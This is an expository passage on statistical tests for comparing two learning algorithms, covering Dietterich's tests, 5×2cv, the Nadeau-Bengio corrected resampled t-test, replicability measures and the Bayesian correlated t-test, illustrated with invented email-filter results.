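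The variances in this example imply a false positive rate of about 11% with 30 splits, 24% with 100 and 66% with 1,000, instead of the nominal 5%. In Dietterich's simulation, the repeated-split t-test had by far the highest false positive rate of the five tests, and he could also raise it by adding splits. The cross-validated t-test did not have this problem when he increased the number of folds.

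The proportions test's Type I error rate also exceeded 5% at some of the algorithms' error rates. Because A and B are weak on opposite halves, their mistakes are negatively correlated, so the formula, which assumes independence, underestimates the noise. McNemar's test avoids this problem by counting the disagreements directly.

The other three tests passed. This was weak evidence for the two based on cross-validation, because the simulated algorithms never trained and so could not be affected by overlapping training sets. Dietterich imitated good and bad training sets in the 10-fold test by adding a random amount to both error rates on each fold, but that does not reproduce the overlap.

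### Decision trees against nearest neighbours

The second round of experiments used two real learning algorithms: C4.5, which grows decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They were run on an artificial problem, Letter Recognition, and a set of medical records on diabetes among Pima Indians. The two algorithms are not equally accurate on any of these problems, so Dietterich weakened the better one until they matched. On the first two problems he gave the nearest-neighbour classifier a distorted measure of distance, and on the diabetes data he made C4.5 make random errors. He had to match the algorithms separately at three training-set sizes because, from a dataset of 300 examples, the 10-fold test trains on 270, the single-split tests on 200 and 5×2cv on 150. He left out the repeated-split t-test, which took a lot of computation and had already failed.

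| Test | False positives, simulation | False positives, real algorithms | Power, real algorithms | Training runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | acceptable | acceptable | slightly below 5×2cv | 1 |
| Two proportions | above 5% at some error rates | acceptable | low | 1 |
| t-test, repeated splits | far above 5% | not run | not run | 30 |
| t-test, 10-fold | acceptable | up to twice the 5% target | highest | 10 |
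| 5×2cv | acceptable | acceptable | slightly above McNemar | 10 |

The proportions test did better here than in the simulation. Dietterich suspects most mistakes fall near the boundary between classes, so even very different algorithms have trouble with the same examples. This overlap makes the formula overstate the noise, which keeps both the false positive rate and the power low.

To measure power, Dietterich damaged the algorithms less, so that a known difference remained. The 10-fold t-test detected the most differences, which must be partly because of its higher false positive rate. He still recommends it to researchers for whom missing a real difference is the worse mistake.

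None of the tests had much power. On Letter Recognition, the tests with acceptable false positive rates detected a difference of about ten percentage points only a third of the time, which Dietterich calls "sobering". On the diabetes data, where the differences were at most about 3.5 points, even the 10-fold test detected them less than 20% of the time.

Such low power is to be expected, because McNemar's test had only 100 test examples. On Letter Recognition, each algorithm was wrong about half the time. If exactly one classifier was wrong on 50 of the 100 examples, the result is significant only when one classifier makes about 15 more errors than the other. The test would then detect a true difference of ten percentage points in roughly a quarter of all datasets, and 80% power would require a true difference of about 20 points. Only a larger test set would raise the power, and a dataset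 of 300 examples is too small to provide one.

### The verdict and the objections to 5×2cv

Dietterich concludes that the t-test over repeated random splits should never be used, because its results "cannot be trusted". This seems justified for claims about which algorithm is better in general, because a researcher who is free to choose the number of splits can make almost any difference significant. A year later, Nadeau and Bengio showed how to repair the formula by adding a variance term for the overlap between splits.

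Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that can run only once and 5×2cv for those that can run ten times. 5×2cv has slightly higher power and directly measures how much the result varies with the training set. He describes all five tests as approximate and his conclusions as tentative, since the conclusions rest on two algorithms and three datasets. The nine questions all assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Riddle writes in *Evaluating Hypothesis and Experimental Design*, a set of lecture slides built around those questions, that this is "almost never the case."

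Dietterich found in simulation that the 5×2cv test also fails when error rates vary widely from one repeat to the next, even if the difference between the algorithms stays the same. He advises checking the error rates before trusting the result, though he saw no such variation on realistic data.

A more common problem is that 5×2cv trains on half the data. With 1,000 emails, it compares A and B after training on 500, while the mail program will train on all 1,000. If the neural network needs more examples than the tree to do well, the tree may win at 500 even though the network would win at 1,000. McNemar's test with an 80/20 split trains on 800 emails, which is closer to 1,000, but leaves only 200 for testing.

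The result also depends on which split comes first. The table shows invented 5×2cv results for the emails, given as B's error rate minus A's in percentage points.

| Repeat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on the second half | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Tested on the first half | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The denominator of t̃ is 1.05 points whatever the order. With 3.2 in the numerator, t̃ is 3.03 and A is significantly better. Any of the other nine differences would give a value below the threshold, down to 0.57. The order of the splits is arbitrary, so the verdict here is a matter of luck. (Bouckaert and Frank later measured how often verdicts change with the random splits.)

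In 1999 Alpaydin proposed a combined F test that uses all ten differences:

F = (sum of the ten squared differences) / (2 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)).

This equals the average of the ten values of t̃² that the different choices of numerator would give, so the order of the runs no longer matters. The test uses an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 4.74. For the record above, F is 3.51, so the difference is not significant, even though A was ahead in all ten runs. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, the combined test is more robust than Dietterich's, with fewer false positives and higher power. Like Dietterich's test, it trains the algorithms on only half the data.

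The training sets from five random halvings also overlap by varying amounts. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removes that variation by cutting the data into eight blocks and combining them so that training sets from different repeats always share a quarter of the dataset. It then merges the ten tables of disagreements into one and applies a version of McNemar's test. In the paper's experiments, this test had an acceptable false positive rate and did better overall than 14 existing tests.

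The merged table has to count for much less than the sum of its parts. Yang and colleagues derive the variance of the estimated disagreement rate e (the proportion of examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets wrong) as

(1 + ρ₁ + 8ρ₂) × e(1 − e) / (5n),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between the two runs of one repeat and ρ₂ the correlation between runs of different repeats. If all the runs were independent, both correlations would be zero, and ten runs on 1,000 emails would be worth 5,000 test examples. But two test halves from different repeats share half their emails. If this is the only source of correlation, ρ₁ is 0 and ρ₂ is 1/2, and the variance becomes e(1 − e)/n. The ten runs are then worth exactly 1,000 test examples, the number of emails in the dataset.

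## The Nadeau-Bengio correction for overlapping splits

Dietterich advised researchers never to use a t-test over repeated random splits. A year later Nadeau and Bengio kept the test and changed one factor in its formula. The usual t-test multiplies the variance of the k differences by 1/k. Their version, known as the corrected resampled t-test, multiplies it by 1/k + n₂/n₁, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test examples. The new factor comes from the variance of a mean of correlated scores and a rough guess at how strong the correlation is. A longer journal version followed in 2003, and researchers still cite it when they compare algorithms over repeated splits.

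### The variance of a mean of correlated scores

Each of k splits of one dataset gives a score, which can be one algorithm's error rate or, with pairing, the difference between A and B on that split. If each score has variance σ² over all possible datasets and splits, and any two scores from the same dataset have correlation ρ, then the covariance of those two scores is ρσ².

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here that means k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so the sum of the scores has variance

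kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by k², as for independent scores, gives

variance of the mean = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

When ρ = 0, the variance is the usual σ²/k. When ρ is positive, extra splits shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². At ρ = 0.2, ten splits give the same variance as 3.6 independent experiments, a hundred splits give the same variance as 4.8, and no number of splits can match more than five.

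The sample variance s² goes wrong as well. It equals half the average squared difference between two of the scores. For two scores with correlation ρ, the expected squared difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

expected value of s² = σ² × (1 − ρ).

Subtracting one score from another removes whatever they have in common. If the dataset happens to favour A by half a point, it does so on every split, so that half point doesn't change the scatter between splits.

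The naive standard error, s/√k, is therefore too small, both because s² underestimates σ² and because dividing by k ignores the covariances. The true variance of the mean is 1 + kρ/(1 − ρ) times the naive formula's average estimate, and this ratio grows with the number of splits. At ρ = 0.2 it is 3.5 with ten splits and 26 with a hundred, which makes the naive standard error too small by factors of 1.9 and 5.1.

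### Which target each standard error serves

This is correct, and so is the claim that random splits of one dataset count as independent draws, with a standard error of σ/√k. The two statements seem to contradict each other, but they concern different targets, and σ has a different meaning in each.

For the dataset target, the 1,000 emails are fixed, so the scores are independent draws from the scores of all possible splits. The variance of that full set of scores is σ²(1 − ρ) in the notation used here, and s² estimates it without bias. The correct standard error for the dataset target is therefore s/√k, which approaches zero as the number of splits grows.

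For the population target, the dataset is one of many that the source of the mail could have supplied. The mean score over all splits of a dataset varies from dataset to dataset, and Nadeau and Bengio show that the variance of this mean, the sampling variance, is exactly ρσ². The variance of a single score is the sum of the sampling variance, ρσ², and the split noise, (1 − ρ)σ², so the correlation between splits, ρ, is the fraction of that variance due to the dataset.

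In the invented email record, A leads by an average of 2 points over ten splits, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error s/√k is 0.32 points and the multiplier for ten scores is 2.26, so a second laboratory using the same 1,000 emails with different random splits should get a lead within about 0.7 points of the dataset target. Someone choosing a junk filter for next year's mail needs a wider margin, and its width depends on ρ.

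### From overlap to the factor n₂/n₁

We can't estimate ρ from the k scores alone, because s² estimates only the product σ²(1 − ρ). A large σ with a large ρ can give the same product as a smaller σ with no correlation. Nadeau and Bengio therefore use a guess for ρ, which they describe as "very naive".

Suppose that the loss on an email depended only on the email and on the size of the training part, and not on which 800 emails the algorithm had trained on. Every email would then carry a fixed loss, with some variance v across the population. A test part averages n₂ of these losses, so a score has variance v/n₂. Two test parts share n₂²/n emails on average, which is 40 in the example. Each shared email adds v/n₂² to the covariance of the two scores, so the covariance comes to v/n. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

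ρ = (v/n) / (v/n₂) = n₂/n.

For an 80/20 split this is 0.2, the fraction of one test part that turns up in another.

It remains to express the variance of the mean in terms of s². Dividing σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) by σ²(1 − ρ) gives 1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ). If ρ is n₂/n, then ρ/(1 − ρ) is n₂/n₁, and the test statistic becomes

t = d̄ / √((1/k + n₂/n₁) × s²),

where d̄ is the mean of the k paired differences. The reference is a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, as before. The correction needs no additional training runs.

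In the email record, the factor is 0.1 + 0.25, so the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.59 points. The t statistic falls from 6.3 to 3.4, which is still above the threshold of 2.26. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead widens from 1.3–2.7 points to 0.7–3.3 points.

The guess doesn't account for the overlap between training parts, which is far larger than the overlap between test parts. Two random training parts of 800 emails share 640 on average. Nadeau and Bengio expect the guess to work for algorithms whose predictors barely change from one training set to the next, such as a simple model with plenty of data or a support vector machine. They expect it to work less well for decision trees and for nearest-neighbour classifiers that consult only a few neighbours. The corrected variance is right on average if the true correlation equals n₂/n, too large if the correlation is lower, and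 too small if it is higher.

A researcher can also try to estimate ρ. In a benchmark of methods for estimating treatment effects, *Beyond Differences* (2026) computes it as

ρ = o_test × s_test + o_train × (1 − s_test).

Here s_test is the share of the variance between runs that comes from the choice of test examples, o_test is the chance that a test example of one run is also a test example of another, and o_train is the same chance for training examples. To find s_test, the benchmark holds the predictions fixed, resamples the test set 200 times, and compares the resulting variance with the variance over all 30 runs. If all of the variance comes from test examples, the formula reduces to the Nadeau-Bengio guess. If some comes from training and the training sets overlap more than the test sets, ρ is higher. The paper describes its estimate as conservative and keeps the classic factor of 0.25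 for datasets where every run trains on the whole available pool.

### The floor on the detectable difference

The table below gives the critical differences, in percentage points, for a two-sided test at 5%, assuming an 80/20 split and a standard deviation of 1 point for the paired differences. The last column gives the false positive rate of the uncorrected test if the true ρ is 0.2.

| Splits (k) | Critical difference, uncorrected | Critical difference, corrected | False positive rate, uncorrected |
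|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 70% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.98 | 100% |

The false positive rates come from a lemma in Nadeau and Bengio's technical report. If the scores are normally distributed and equally correlated, and the two algorithms are equally good, then the uncorrected t statistic follows a t distribution only after multiplication by

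√((1 − ρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With ten splits and ρ = 0.2, this is 0.53. Applying the usual threshold of 2.26 is therefore equivalent to applying a threshold of 1.21 to a variable that has a t distribution, and the test finds a significant difference between two equally good algorithms in 26% of datasets. The effective threshold falls to 0.70 with thirty splits and 0.39 with a hundred.

The critical difference in the corrected column barely falls after thirty splits. Going from 5 splits to 30 lowers it by 0.77 points. Going from 30 to 100 more than triples the computation but lowers it by only 0.08, and all further splits together can lower it by only another 0.03. The minimum detectable difference also levels off. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.9 points with ten splits and 1.5 with thirty, and no number of splits can reduce this requirement below 1.4.

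Changing the proportions of the split doesn't remove the floor. A smaller test part reduces n₂/n₁, but it also makes each score noisier. Under the fixed-loss assumption the two effects cancel, because s² × n₂/n₁ equals v/n on average, which is the variance of a single test on n fresh examples. Only a larger dataset lowers this variance, and halving the floor takes four times as many examples. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), which uses the corrected test to compare predictors of cognitive scores from brain scans, likewise reports that the test statistic grows with the square root of the number of people scanned.

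The lemma also shows how much a wrong guess at ρ changes the false positive rate. With ten splits and an assumed correlation of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.3 raises the corrected test's rate from 5% to about 10%, and a true correlation of 0.1 lowers it to just under 2%. With unlimited splits and a true correlation of 0.3, the rate is 13%. These errors are far from ideal, but the correction answers Dietterich's main complaint, that a researcher could make almost any difference significant by adding splits.

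### The simulation on printed letters

Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction on Letter Recognition, one of the datasets Dietterich had used. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each from the 20,000 available. They compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which they weakened to match the tree, as in Dietterich's experiments. This was a fairly hard test because these are the two kinds of algorithm for which they had doubts about their own guess.

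They compared five tests at a nominal false positive rate of 10%:

- a t-test on the losses from a single split, closely related to McNemar's test
- the uncorrected t-test over repeated splits
- Dietterich's 5×2cv test
- the corrected resampled t-test
- the "conservative Z", a second test of their own that estimates the variance differently

For a fair comparison, all five tests had to concern predictors trained on 150 examples, because 5×2cv trains on half the data. The tests over repeated splits used 15 splits. One version tested on the other 150 examples in each split. Another tested on only 30, which gives the usual 5-to-1 ratio of training to test examples but leaves 40% of the data unused in each split.

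The paper calls the uncorrected test's false positive rate "ridiculously high". Setting ρ to n₂/n in the lemma gives a predicted rate of about 67% for the version with equal halves and 39% for the version with 30 test examples. The single-split t-test also rejected too often because it treats the test losses as independent. They all come from the same predictor, so an unlucky training set raises all of them together. The other three tests had false positive rates close to 10%.

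Of those three, 5×2cv had the least power, less even than the versions of the new tests that had discarded 40% of the data. Nadeau and Bengio attribute this to its numerator, which contains a single difference, while the other tests average 15 differences.

They also ran their two tests with the more usual 90/10 split. The false positive rates were mostly right or slightly too low, and the two tests had about the same power. They tried up to 25 splits and found that using more than 15 added little power. The variance factor explains this, since replacing 15 splits with an unlimited number would lower the standard error by 21% with a 90/10 split and by 11% with an 80/20 split.

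The conference paper describes these results as a small part of a much larger study. They cover one dataset and one pair of algorithms, so on their own they show that the correction can work where its assumption is doubtful, but not that it usually does.

### A deliberately conservative estimate

The conservative Z avoids guessing ρ by measuring the variation between datasets directly. With 1,000 emails, the researcher divides them at random into two halves of 500. On each half, the researcher runs the complete experiment, with k random splits that each test on 200 emails and train on the remaining 300, and records A's mean lead over B. The two halves have no emails in common, so the two mean leads are independent. Half of their squared difference is then an unbiased estimate of the variance of such a mean, including the sampling variance. A single estimate of this kind is very noisy, so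 the researcher repeats the halving M times and averages:

estimated variance = (sum of the M squared differences) / 2M.

This is the variance for experiments on 500 emails with 300 in training, but the researcher wants the variance for 1,000 emails with 800 in training. Nadeau and Bengio argue that the smaller experiment has the larger variance. They prove that the variance cannot increase as the number of splits or the size of the test part grows. They only conjecture that the same is true for the size of the training part, on the idea that predictors trained on more data differ less from one another. If the conjecture holds, the estimate is too large on average, which makes the test more likely to miss real differences.

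How much the standard error is overestimated depends on the algorithms. Two test parts of 200 overlap twice as much in a pool of 500 as in a pool of 1,000. Even if the losses are fixed, so that the training set has no effect, this extra overlap makes the standard error about a third too large with 15 splits.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Nadeau and Bengio recommend between 5 and 10 halvings. With ten halvings and 15 splits, each algorithm trains 300 extra times, though on smaller training sets. The corrected t-test probably became more popular because it had similar power in the simulations and needs no extra runs. The conservative Z still makes sense when training takes little compute and the algorithms are so sensitive to their training data that n₂/n is an implausible estimate of the correlation between splits.

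### Why the scores alone cannot give an unbiased variance

Nadeau and Bengio proved that no general unbiased estimator of the variance can be built from linear and quadratic terms in the individual test losses, which is how variance estimators normally work. Such an estimator would make both the guess and the extra halvings unnecessary. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) quotes the 2003 version of the theorem.

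The argument is short. Let μ be the expected loss, or the expected difference in loss between A and B. Three quantities describe how the individual losses vary:

- a, the variance of a single loss
- b, the covariance of two losses from the same test part
- c, the covariance of two losses from different splits

The variance of the mean over k splits is

c + (b − c)/k + (a − b)/(n₂k).

If we collect the terms, the coefficients of a, b and c add up to 1.

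An estimator of the variance can use only products of losses. The square of a loss has expected value μ² + a, the product of two losses from the same test part has expected value μ² + b, and the product of two losses from different splits has expected value μ² + c. Since μ is unknown, the estimator has to weight the products so that μ² cancels, which happens only if the weights add up to 0. The weights on a, b and c then also add up to 0, so the estimator can estimate differences such as a − b and b − c, but not the variance of the average loss, where the weights on a, b and c add up to 1.

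B may have a low error rate on every split because it is a good algorithm or because this sample of emails contains unusually few newsletters. We can't tell which from a single dataset.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved the corresponding result for K-fold cross-validation, that no estimator of the variance is unbiased under all distributions. The test parts no longer overlap, but the covariance matrix of the losses still has only three distinct components. In numerical experiments that varied the number of folds and the difficulty of the learning problem, they confirmed that estimators that ignore the correlations can grossly underestimate the variance.

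The qualifier "under all distributions" matters because a researcher who makes an assumption about the correlation can get an unbiased estimate if that assumption is true. One such assumption is ρ = n₂/n.

Another way around the obstacle is to use small training sets. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues, 2013) shows that an unbiased estimator of the variance exists if the dataset has at least 2n₁ + 2 examples. That is enough for two non-overlapping training sets of size n₁ and a separate test example for each. The two resulting losses are independent, so the expected value of their product is μ², which the variance estimate requires. For a dataset of 1,000 emails, the condition limits the training size to 499.

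For deterministic learning algorithms, Fuchs and colleagues derive from this a test whose false positive rate converges to the nominal one as the dataset grows. They applied it to lasso regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and found no significant difference between two penalty settings on gene expression data. As in 5×2cv, the algorithms are trained on at most half the data, whereas the corrected t-test allows a larger training set but lacks the guarantee on the false positive rate.

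### The corrected test in recent papers

Nadeau and Bengio derived their factor for independent random splits, but many researchers now apply it to repeated K-fold cross-validation, with k equal to the number of passes times the number of folds. The derivation doesn't carry over exactly, because two test parts from the same pass share no examples. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) examines a related problem, testing whether a treatment works better for some people than for others, with one fold left out at a time. With a single explanatory variable, the correction overstates the variance when there are few folds and understates it when there are many. The estimate also doesn't converge to a normal distribution in that case, and adjusting the variance can't fix this. The ordinary paired t-test understates the variance whenever the folds are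 positively correlated.

The correction often makes a significant difference nonsignificant. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an example with 50 paired differences from repeated 10-fold cross-validation, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The naive test gives t = 4.42 and a p-value of 0.000055. With the correction, t is 1.73 and the p-value is 0.091. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, even unlimited repeats of the cross-validation would raise t only to 1.88, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

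Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used the corrected test on a small medical dataset, where the floor is high. The dataset had measurements from thousands of gene probes for blood samples from 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease. They asked whether a random forest, which combines many decision trees, does as well with 50 selected probes as with 1,000. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

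Three passes of 5-fold cross-validation gave 15 paired scores. The average was 0.844 with 1,000 probes and 0.811 with 50. With a variance factor of 1/15 + 1/4, the difference of 0.033 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.065 to 0.130 and a p-value of 0.486. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 for the paired differences. Without the correction, the interval would have run from about −0.01 to 0.08. It would still have included zero, but a large loss would have looked much less likely.

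Datta and Miranda Soberanis report a 20-fold reduction in panel size "with no detectable loss of discrimination". That is accurate, but the experiment had little power to detect a loss. Its critical difference was 0.10, and a true loss had to be about 0.14 to be detected with 80% power. They report that a loss as large as 0.113 remains possible, and they leave it to a study with more patients to test whether the small panel is at most 0.05 worse. Even with unlimited splits, detecting a loss of 0.05 with 80% power would take about 300 people, if the smallest detectable loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people.

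The same paper reports that repeated splits can be identical. Researchers who have several recordings per patient must keep each patient's recordings in the same fold, and the Python library scikit-learn provides a function, GroupKFold, for this. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the rows of a voice dataset ten times and got the same division of patients into folds every time, because GroupKFold assigns groups to folds by size. Counting those ten repetitions of five splits as 50 different splits would lower 1/k from 0.2 to 0.02 without adding any information, and the corrected standard error would be 23% too small.

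Even with k counted correctly, the corrected test supports claims only about the population that the examples represent. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) compares ways of predicting how much work a software project will take, applying the corrected test to 100 random splits of each of four datasets of past projects. The correction allows for the projects that the splits share, but as the paper points out, it "does not turn a fixed dataset into a sample of organizations". If all the projects in a dataset come from a few companies, the test supports claims only about projects like theirs. The paper therefore does not pool the four datasets into one overall estimate.

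## Bouckaert and Frank on verdicts that change with the splits

Suppose two researchers compare A and B on the same 1,000 emails, using the same test and ten random splits each, but their splits differ because they used different random seeds. One finds a significant difference and the other doesn't, although neither has made a mistake. The Nadeau-Bengio correction limits false positives but does not rule out such disagreements. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Significance Tests for Comparing Learning Algorithms*, argued that researchers should also judge a test by its replicability, which is low if the verdict depends strongly on the random splits.

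*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) reports the same problem in an experiment on StudentLife, a dataset of smartphone recordings from students. Across six random divisions of the participants into five folds, three different candidate models came out best. The AUROC of one fixed procedure ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82, depending only on the division.

### The probability that two researchers agree

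Bouckaert at first called an experiment replicable if ten repetitions with different splits all gave the same verdict. This measure depends on the number of repetitions. If 5% of split draws lead to a significant result, ten repetitions all agree 60% of the time, but a hundred almost never do. Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, therefore defined replicability as the probability that two repetitions on the same dataset agree. If a test finds a significant difference with probability p, two researchers agree with probability

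r = p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 0.3, both find a difference 9% of the time and neither does 49% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. Agreement is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 50%.

To estimate r, a researcher repeats the whole experiment n times and counts the pairs of repetitions that agree. If i of the n results are significant, the share of agreeing pairs is

(i(i − 1) + (n − i)(n − i − 1)) / (n(n − 1)).

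With three significant results in ten, the estimate is 48/90, or 53%. Bouckaert proved that this estimate is unbiased and has the lowest variance of any unbiased weighted count of agreeing pairs.

Two researchers can get different verdicts from the 5×2cv test even when they use the same ten half-splits, because the numerator uses only the difference from the first one. In the invented 5×2cv record for the emails, only one of the ten possible numerators gave a significant result. If each researcher put the half-splits in random order, their verdicts would agree 82% of the time. With different half-splits, the denominator would vary too.

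### Naive Bayes against decision trees

Bouckaert measured false positives, power and replicability on artificial data, using 1,000 datasets from each of four random sources. Each dataset had 300 examples, with ten yes-or-no variables and two equally common classes. The experiments compared C4.5, the decision-tree algorithm in Dietterich's experiments, with naive Bayes, which treats the variables as independent within each class. In the first source all variables were independent, so neither algorithm could learn anything and any significant difference was a false positive. In the other three, C4.5 was better by 2.8, 5.8 and 11.3 percentage points on average.

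Bouckaert repeated each experiment ten times per dataset and tested at the 5% level. Every row below except the last uses Wilcoxon's test, a rank test for paired differences. Bouckaert reports similar results for the t-test. The last column gives the probability of agreement, converted from his rescaled measure, for whichever source had the lowest average.

| Differences used in the test | False positives | Power at 2.8 points | Power at 5.8 points | Agreement |
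|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 15% | 28% | 48% | 67% |
| One pass of 10-fold | 11% | 23% | 46% | 73% |
| Ten passes, all 100 differences | 55% | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Ten passes, one average per pass | 60% | 79% | 90% | 78% |
| Ten passes, sorted and averaged | 4% | 20% | 47% | 90% |
| The same, with a t-test | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% |

Two researchers using different random splits would reach different verdicts a third of the time. Repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times makes them agree more often, but treating the 100 resulting differences as independent gives a false positive rate of 55%. Testing the ten per-pass averages instead, as the machine-learning toolkit Weka recommended at the time, is no better. Those averages differ only because of the random splits, so the test leaves out the variance that comes from sampling the data.

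Bouckaert devised the sorting method. It sorts the ten differences within each pass, then averages the lowest from each pass, the second-lowest from each pass, and so on. The ten resulting averages keep roughly the spread of a single pass. The false positive rate is correct, but the power is lower than with the other methods that use ten passes. Much of those methods' extra power must come from their tendency to reject whether or not a difference exists.

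Even the sorted t-test sometimes gave different verdicts when repeated on the same real dataset. Bouckaert compared naive Bayes, C4.5 and a nearest-neighbour classifier in pairs on 27 public datasets, repeating each test ten times. The ten verdicts differed in 11 of the 81 comparisons. For C4.5 against nearest neighbours on the Pima diabetes data, the difference was significant in four repetitions and not in the other six. In further experiments with 10 to 100 passes, replicability rose consistently with the number of passes.

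### Correcting the variance or the degrees of freedom

According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Bouckaert and Frank found 5×2cv unsatisfactory and chose the corrected resampled t-test. For R passes of K-fold cross-validation, k is RK and each test part is 1/(K − 1) the size of its training part, so the statistic becomes

t = d̄ / √((1/(RK) + 1/(K − 1)) × s²),

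with RK − 1 degrees of freedom. The software packages correctR, for the language R, and correctipy, for Python, implement it.

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017) compares naive Bayes with AODE, a refinement that relaxes its independence assumption, on the *anneal* dataset, using ten passes of 10-fold cross-validation. AODE led by 1.94 percentage points on average, and the 100 differences had a standard deviation of 1.58 points. The corrected test multiplies the variance of the differences by 1/100 + 1/9, or 0.121, which gives a standard error of 0.55 points and a t of 3.5. The uncorrected formula would give a t of 12.3. AODE's lead is significant either way, but the smallest significant lead is about 1.1 points with the correction and 0.3 without it.

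Bouckaert proposed another remedy in 2003. He argued that overlapping splits carry fewer degrees of freedom than the usual count, and that researchers should find the right number by experiment. They can apply the test to many artificial datasets on which the two algorithms are equally good, and lower the degrees of freedom until only 5% of the results are significant. In Bouckaert's notation the t statistic is

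t = d̄ × √(df + 1) / s,

so a lower df raises the standard error as well as the multiplier from the t distribution.

The two remedies can give almost the same threshold. For 100 differences with standard deviation s, the corrected test requires a mean difference of 0.69s. Bouckaert's formula requires 0.72s with nine degrees of freedom and 0.67s with ten, so the correction is equivalent to cutting the degrees of freedom from 99 to between nine and ten. The equivalent number would stay below eleven even with unlimited passes.

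The sorting method may need no correction simply because it treats 100 differences as ten, which gives a threshold of about 0.67s if the differences are normally distributed. Bouckaert suggests instead that the ten averages are close to independent, but that is hard to accept because the values were sorted before averaging.

An advantage of calibration is that the simulated algorithms train on overlapping data, whereas the Nadeau-Bengio guess ignores the overlap between training parts. But the result may not hold for algorithms that react differently to a change of training set, and each new sampling scheme needs its own simulation. The variance correction needs only the sizes of the training and test parts, which is probably why it is more widely used.

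### Agreement on the wrong answer

More splits bring two researchers' mean differences closer together, because both means estimate the same dataset target. The chance that their verdicts also agree depends on how far that target is from the test's threshold. The table below shows this probability for 80/20 splits if the paired differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point.

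| A's average lead over all splits of the dataset | Corrected, 10 splits | Corrected, 100 splits | Uncorrected, 10 splits | Uncorrected, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 94% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| 1 point | 62% | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| 1.5 points | 56% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 2 points | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 splits, two researchers who use the corrected test almost always agree unless A's lead is close to the threshold of 1 point. With the uncorrected test they agree in every row, because both find A significantly better even when it leads by only half a point. If the correlation between splits is 0.2, sampling variance alone will make two equally good algorithms differ by at least half a point on about a third of datasets, and the second researcher would then confirm the first one's false positive.

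A test can also be replicable because it hardly ever finds anything. *Classifier comparison using precision* (2016) applied Bouckaert and Frank's measure to a dataset on diabetic eye disease. As the test part got smaller, replicability with 40% of the examples fell sharply and then rose again because more and more tests failed to reject. Eve and colleagues ran the corrected test on medical images and checked its verdicts against a very large set of additional images. In nine of the fourteen comparisons with a real difference, the test on 20 splits missed it in all 50 runs. Replicability is therefore useful only for choosing between tests with similar false positive rates and power.

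### A margin of practical equivalence

Verdicts change with the splits partly because a significance test turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no. Benavoli and colleagues object more generally that researchers want to know how probable it is that one algorithm is better, and by how much, and that they can't get this from a p-value.

The Bayesian correlated t-test, which Corani and Benavoli proposed in 2015, gives such a probability. It assumes that the differences are normally distributed around a true mean difference and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The test sets ρ to Nadeau and Bengio's n₂/n, because the maximum likelihood estimate of ρ is zero whatever the scores. A prior distribution describes which values of the true difference are plausible before the experiment, and combining it with the data gives a posterior distribution.

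Benavoli and colleagues use a flat prior, which makes the posterior a t distribution with the mean, standard error and degrees of freedom of the corrected test. For *anneal*, it is centred on a lead of 1.94 points for AODE, with a standard error of 0.55 and 99 degrees of freedom. The probability that AODE is better by any margin is 99.97%, which is 1 minus the one-sided p-value.

The test becomes more informative with a margin of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues set it at 1 percentage point in either direction. On *anneal*, a lead of 1 point is (1.94 − 1)/0.55, or 1.7 standard errors, below the centre of the posterior. The probabilities are:

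- 95.4% that AODE is better by more than 1 point
- 4.6% that the two algorithms are practically equivalent
- less than 0.0001% that naive Bayes is better by more than 1 point

Benavoli and colleagues accept a conclusion if its probability exceeds 95%. This rule follows from treating a wrong decision as 20 times as bad as no decision. On *anneal*, AODE just passes. In the ten email splits, A leads by 2 points with a standard error of 0.59. The probability of a lead above 1 point is 94%, so they would make no decision, even though the lead is significant under the corrected t-test.

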